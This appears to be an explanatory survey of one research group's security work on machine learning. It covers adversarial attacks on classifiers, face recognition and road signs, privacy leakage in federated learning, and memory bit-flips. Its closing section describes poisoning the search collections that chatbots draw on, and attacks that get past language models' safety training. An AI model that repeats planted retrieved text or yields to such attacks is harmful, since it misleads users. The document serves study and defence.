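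The VMware work concerned software that nobody need be attacking. A data centre has a queue of computing jobs, and a scheduler decides which to run next. On his website, Sharif lists a 2022 paper, *Scalable Verification of GNN-based Job Schedulers*, about schedulers that use a graph neural network. This is a network that takes in items and the connections between them, such as the stages of a job and which stages must wait for others. Testing such a scheduler on a million queues shows only how it handles those queues. To verify it means to prove a statement of the form

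for every x in X, f(x) satisfies P

where X is a set of possible queues, f(x) is the scheduler's decision and P is a rule, for example that a user can never jump the queue by exaggerating the size of a job. One common way to do this is to follow whole ranges of values through the network. If a and b can each be anything from 0 to 1, a unit that computes max(0, 2a − b) must give a result between 0 and 2, and those limits pass to the next layer. If the final limits rule out any bad decision, the proof is complete. If they are too loose to settle the matter, the verifier can split the ranges and try again, but the number of cases can grow very quickly, which is why the paper's title promises a "scalable" method. A proof also covers only the rule and the set of queues that someone thought to write down.

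## The research group at Tel Aviv University since 2021

The PLUS Group studies both machine learning and computer users, but most of Sharif's papers since 2021 are about machine learning. He is usually the last author, a position that in computer science often goes to the head of the group. The first authors include Amit Cohen, Tsufit Shua, Matan Ben-Tov, Nadav Gat, Zebin Yun and Nadav Benedek. Up to March 2025, dblp lists Sharif as first author of only one paper from these years, *DrSec* (2024), which is about protecting the individual computers in a network.

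Sharif has continued to study users, but on a smaller scale. In 2022 he and Daniel Kats published a study of whether people can recognise social bots (social media accounts run by software). In 2024 Sharif and Yukiko Sawaya, his co-author on the seven-country survey, published a new security questionnaire with two colleagues. According to its title, the answers predict behaviour, which would address the main weakness of the earlier survey.

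### Stronger attacks for measuring robustness

Developers usually measure a model's robustness by attacking it and counting how often it still gives the right answer, so a weak attack makes the model look safer than it is. In *Constrained Gradient Descent* (2021), Lin, Lucas and colleagues, including Bauer, Reiter and Sharif, examined why the best white-box attacks sometimes fail.

One cause was the Carlini and Wagner formula, which compares the target class only with whichever other class has the highest score at that moment. Suppose the target scores 2.0 and the other classes score 5.0, 4.9 and 1.0. The attack lowers the 5.0, which leaves the 4.9 as the highest. It then lowers the 4.9, and the first class's score may rise again. In one test against a defended model, the model's answer returned to the same class at least ten times for 226 of 512 images.

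The team's replacement adds up the gaps for every class that scores higher than the target t:

Σ max(0, s(c) + δ − s(t))

The sum runs over all classes c, and δ is a tiny number that breaks ties. In the example, the total is 3.0 + 2.9 = 5.9, and each step pushes both leading classes down. With this formula, the existing attack Auto-PGD found between 0.5% and 12.3% more adversarial examples, depending on the model and the images.

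The team also changed how the attack keeps within its size limit. After each step, Auto-PGD moves any pixel that has passed the limit back to it, which can undo some of the attack's progress. Constrained Gradient Descent lets pixels go past the limit for a while but adds a penalty. If a pixel started at 0.50 and may change by up to 0.03, a value of 0.55 is 0.02 too high, and the penalty is 0.02² = 0.0004. The attack gives these penalties more weight if pixels stay past the limit. With this change, the attack found 0.3% to 1.3% more examples and took 11% to 19% less time, so the larger gains came from the new formula.

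The researchers had to tune one of the attack's settings separately for each defence, which is a practical drawback. In a later paper they went back to Auto-PGD, which they considered the strongest attack of its kind that needs no such tuning.

### Counting the errors that matter

Researchers with better attacks still have to decide which errors to count. They would face this choice even if they tested two models on 100 speed-limit signs and found every error an attacker could cause.

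| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Signs mistaken for a slightly different speed limit | 20 | 0 |
| Signs mistaken for a stop sign | 0 | 20 |
| Robustness, counting all errors | 80% | 80% |
| Robustness, counting only false stop signs | 100% | 80% |

The models score the same on the usual measure, but only Model B's errors are useful to an attacker who wants self-driving cars to brake suddenly so that the cars behind hit them.

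Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2023), in *Group-based Robustness*, proposed a measure for such cases. In its simplest form it is

1 − Pr[(s, t) is in W]

where s is the true class, t is the model's answer after the attack, and W is the set of errors that would help the attacker. The attacker may still make only small changes to the input. For the braking attack, W includes mistaking a 120 km/h sign for a limit of 60 or less, or for a stop, no-entry or no-vehicles sign. From a 20 km/h sign, only the last three would help. The full definition also covers attacks that need several errors at once, such as burglars who must impersonate three different bank employees to open a vault.

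To see whether the new measure adds anything, the team trained 1,200 traffic-sign models, 100 copies for each of 12 combinations of network design and training method. The copies differed only in their random starting values. Within each combination, group-based robustness correlated only weakly (between −0.4 and 0.4) with ordinary accuracy and the two usual measures of robustness. Near-identical copies tend to have similar scores on the older measures, which makes a strong correlation less likely. Still, copies with similar scores on the older measures could differ widely on the new one, which is a problem for anyone choosing between them.

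Measuring group-based robustness by attacking each wanted class in turn is slow when there are many. Lin and colleagues adapted their earlier formula so that a single attack aims to rank any one of the wanted classes above all the unwanted ones. This attack succeeded about as often as attacking each wanted class separately. It took the same time as attacking one wanted class chosen at random and found up to 15 times as many successful changes.

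They also modified adversarial training to concentrate on the harmful errors. In the burglary scenario, this gave up to 3.52 times the group-based robustness of existing defences, with similar accuracy on normal images. The developer has to know in advance which errors an attacker would want, which is easier for a bank vault than for a general-purpose system. Some of the evidence is indirect because the team couldn't find or train a well-defended face recogniser for more than 60 people, so it used a model that recognises 1,000 kinds of object instead.

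### What can change in a database record

In Sharif's malware research, the altered programs still had to run. Database records raise a similar problem, because many combinations of values are impossible. For example, if 20% of a web page's links lead to other sites, its links can't all be empty. An attack that ignores such rules may mislead a classifier with a record that no real page could produce.

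*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) learns these rules from the data. Database researchers call them denial constraints, and each one lists conditions that cannot all hold at once. CaFA accepts a rule if no more than 1% of the training data breaks it, so a few faulty records don't make it reject a useful rule. It then looks for a small change that misleads the classifier and adjusts the result to satisfy the rules.

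CaFA keeps its changes small in two ways. It limits each numerical change to one-thirtieth of that column's range, so a bank balance that varies by 30,000 euros could move by at most 1,000. This addresses one of Sharif's objections to Lp-norms, since an ordinary norm treats one extra euro and one extra year of age as equal changes. CaFA can also change fewer columns, by repeatedly restoring the least useful one and trying again.

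A good set of rules should accept real records and reject impossible ones. The researchers tested this on a bank's marketing data and created the impossible records using four rules that people had identified by hand.

| Rules | Number of rules | Real records accepted | Impossible records rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method from earlier work | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| CaFA, chosen set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
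| CaFA, largest set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

Earlier researchers had concluded that such rules make models much harder to attack, because their best attack on a phishing detector succeeded only 60% of the time. With the same kind of rules, CaFA succeeded 87.6% of the time. A standard attack reached 67.1% after Ben-Tov's team tuned it, so some of the earlier difficulty probably came from weak attacks. The 87.6% figure does not measure real-world success, because rules of this kind had let through most of the impossible bank records.

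The team therefore also tried the attack on 11 real phishing websites. They edited the pages by hand, using CaFA's output as a guide, and six then got past the detector while looking the same to a visitor. The learned rules did not improve on changing as few features as possible, because they missed subtle relationships, such as those between different kinds of link. The detector was the researchers' own neural network and used only ten features of each page. Commercial filters often combine several checks, and Ben-Tov and colleagues left tests of such systems to future work.

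### Face recognition in the dark

The 2016 glasses were made for ordinary cameras. Many access-control systems instead use near-infrared light, which is just beyond visible red, because it works in the dark. There was some reason to hope that these systems would be harder to mislead, because their images change less with the lighting. Each pixel also has one brightness value instead of three colour values, so an attacker has fewer values to alter.

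Cohen and Sharif (2023), in *Accessorize in the Dark*, tested six near-infrared models. These turn each face into a list of numbers and compare it with the lists for known people, using cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The system names the known person with the highest similarity. To dodge it, an attacker has to look less similar to their own entry and more similar to someone else's. For impersonation, the researchers aimed to make the similarity to the target clearly higher than to anyone else, so that small printing errors would not change the match.

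In physical tests with printed glasses, dodging worked 98% of the time and impersonation 78%. The researchers then tested a defence, training the model on faces partly covered by adversarial rectangles. The success rate for impersonation fell to 37%, but dodging still worked 97% of the time. The defence would be more useful against impersonation at a locked door than against people dodging surveillance cameras.

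These were white-box attacks, but the researchers found that digital versions often transferred to other near-infrared models. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) later reported an average success rate of 82% in physical tests with a patch invisible to people. Near-infrared cameras alone do not seem to offer much protection.

### Why attacks transfer

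Attacks can transfer because models trained for the same task often rely on some of the same features. But an attack fails on other models if it exploits a quirk of the one the attacker used to prepare it.

One remedy is to make the attack work on many altered copies of the image:

maximise (1/n) Σ Loss(Tᵢ(x + r), y)

Here y is the correct class, and each Tᵢ is a different alteration, such as shifting the image or changing its colours. A change r that still works under all of them is less likely to depend on one model's quirks. Developers use the same alterations, called data augmentations, to help models handle new images. In *The Ultimate Combo* (2024), Yun, Sharif and two colleagues studied how combining augmentations improves transferability. Keeping a model's internals secret therefore gives defenders only limited protection.

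### Redesigning road signs

Most defences change the model. Shua suggested changing what the model looks at, since governments decide what road signs look like. Shua, David and Sharif (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, set out to find both a set of sign designs S and a model F that do well against the worst attack:

minimise over S and F: the average of [max over r of Loss(F(x + r), y)]

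Here x is a picture of a sign made to the design S, and y is its correct class. Ordinary adversarial training solves the same problem while keeping the signs fixed.

The researchers kept each sign's outer shape, because drivers recognise a triangle as a warning, and changed only the symbol inside. For each of seven signs, they collected five alternative drawings of the symbol from the internet. The program took each sign in turn, trained models with every available drawing, and kept the drawing that gave the most robust result. It then adjusted the symbols' colours in small steps while continuing to train the model. To test the designs, the team inserted them into photographs of Austrian roads and simulated effects such as blur and poor light.

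They tested two kinds of attack separately and produced a different set of signs for each. One attack made small changes across the whole image, and the other added four stickers that together covered about 5% of it. All the models in the table had adversarial training.

| Attack | Signs | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes everywhere | Standard | 87.8% | 49.3% |
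| Small changes everywhere | Redesigned | 93.5% | 74.4% |
| Stickers | Standard | 95.8% | 67.5% |
| Stickers | Redesigned | 97.1% | 83.9% |

Unusually, the defence also improved accuracy on normal images. Most of the benefit came from the colours. The search mostly chose extreme colours, but it worked much better than giving the symbols extreme colours at random.

People could still recognise the signs. In an online study with 108 participants, accuracy was 94% for the standard signs, 93% for those designed to resist stickers, and 90% for those designed to resist small changes. Only the drop to 90% was statistically significant. Participants saw a key to the signs beforehand and had time to think, so the study is weak evidence of how well a driver would recognise an unfamiliar sign at speed.

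The main gap in the evidence is that Shua and colleagues simulated every attack digitally. They expected real stickers to work less well because of printing and camera errors. Jinghan Yang, in *RED*, independently proposed redesigning road signs to resist patches, tested the idea physically, and reported that it greatly reduced the models' vulnerability. Replacing signs would still cost money, and a real road system uses far more than seven classes of sign. The idea may be easier to apply to objects that are replaced regularly, or to signs on a closed site such as a warehouse.

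### Private data and shared training

Federated learning is one way for hospitals to train a model together without showing each other their patients' records. A central server sends the current model to each hospital, which calculates how the model should change to fit its own records and sends back only those changes. The server combines them, updates the model and starts again.

The changes can still reveal private information. Many classifiers add a number called a bias to each class's score. With the usual training formula, the calculated change (the gradient) for the bias of class c is

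average probability given to c − share of records labelled c

Suppose a hospital uses a single record, and the model gives three diagnoses probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the second diagnosis is correct, the three gradients are 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1. Only the correct diagnosis has a negative gradient, so the server can identify it without seeing the record. With many records in a batch, the server must first estimate the average probabilities, and can then work out roughly how many patients have each diagnosis.

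Sharif and Gat described a general attack based on these gradients in *Harmful Bias* (2024). Keeping the records at the hospital is therefore not enough to keep their contents private. Even a list of diagnoses without names could reveal a patient's condition if the batch is small or the server already knows whose records are in it.

Gat and Yun also worked with Sharif on the more practical *Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Genomic Research* (2024), which describes a real deployment of a system for research on genetic data. These data are especially sensitive because people cannot change their genes after a leak, and they share many of them with relatives. Sharif is also an investigator on DAPSA (Data Access with Privacy, Security, and Accountability), which the IWiT Lab, a privacy research group at Tel Aviv University, lists as running from 2022 to 2026.

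### Memory errors, search engines and language models

*Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models* (2024), by Benedek, Matan Levy and Sharif, studies how to find the bits in a model that do the most damage when changed. An attacker who can tamper with a computer's memory may be able to damage a model this way without touching its inputs or training data. A model's learned values are stored as ones and zeros, called bits, and some matter far more than others. In the common 32-bit format, changing one particular bit of the number 0.5 turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can overwhelm everything else in the calculation. Knowing which bits are most damaging could also help a defender decide which parts of memory to check most often.

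Search engines that compare texts by meaning have a different weakness. They use a neural network to turn each passage and the user's query into lists of numbers, called embeddings. They return the passages whose embeddings are most similar to the query's, much as the near-infrared systems match faces. This lets a search for "car repair" find a page about fixing automobiles. Many chatbots use such searches to find material for their answers.

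In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) studied what happens when someone adds passages written to rank highly to a searchable collection. Earlier research had shown that this was possible, but according to the paper it had mostly used basic attacks and easier settings, such as targeting a single known query. In an example on their poster, which used passages about Harry Potter, a planted passage praising the villain moved to the top of the results, above passages with facts about the films. A reader would probably notice that the planted text was odd, but a chatbot might repeat its message without showing the source.

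*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tested eight embedding models and found that planted text could still reach the search results almost every time, at little cost. Companies that let outsiders add to a searchable collection therefore need to check what goes into it and treat retrieved text as untrusted.

Ben-Tov, Mor Geva and Sharif (2025) found that some attacks on language models' safety training work by gaining unusually strong influence over how a model processes a request. Reducing this influence at least halved the attacks' success, with little loss of usefulness.
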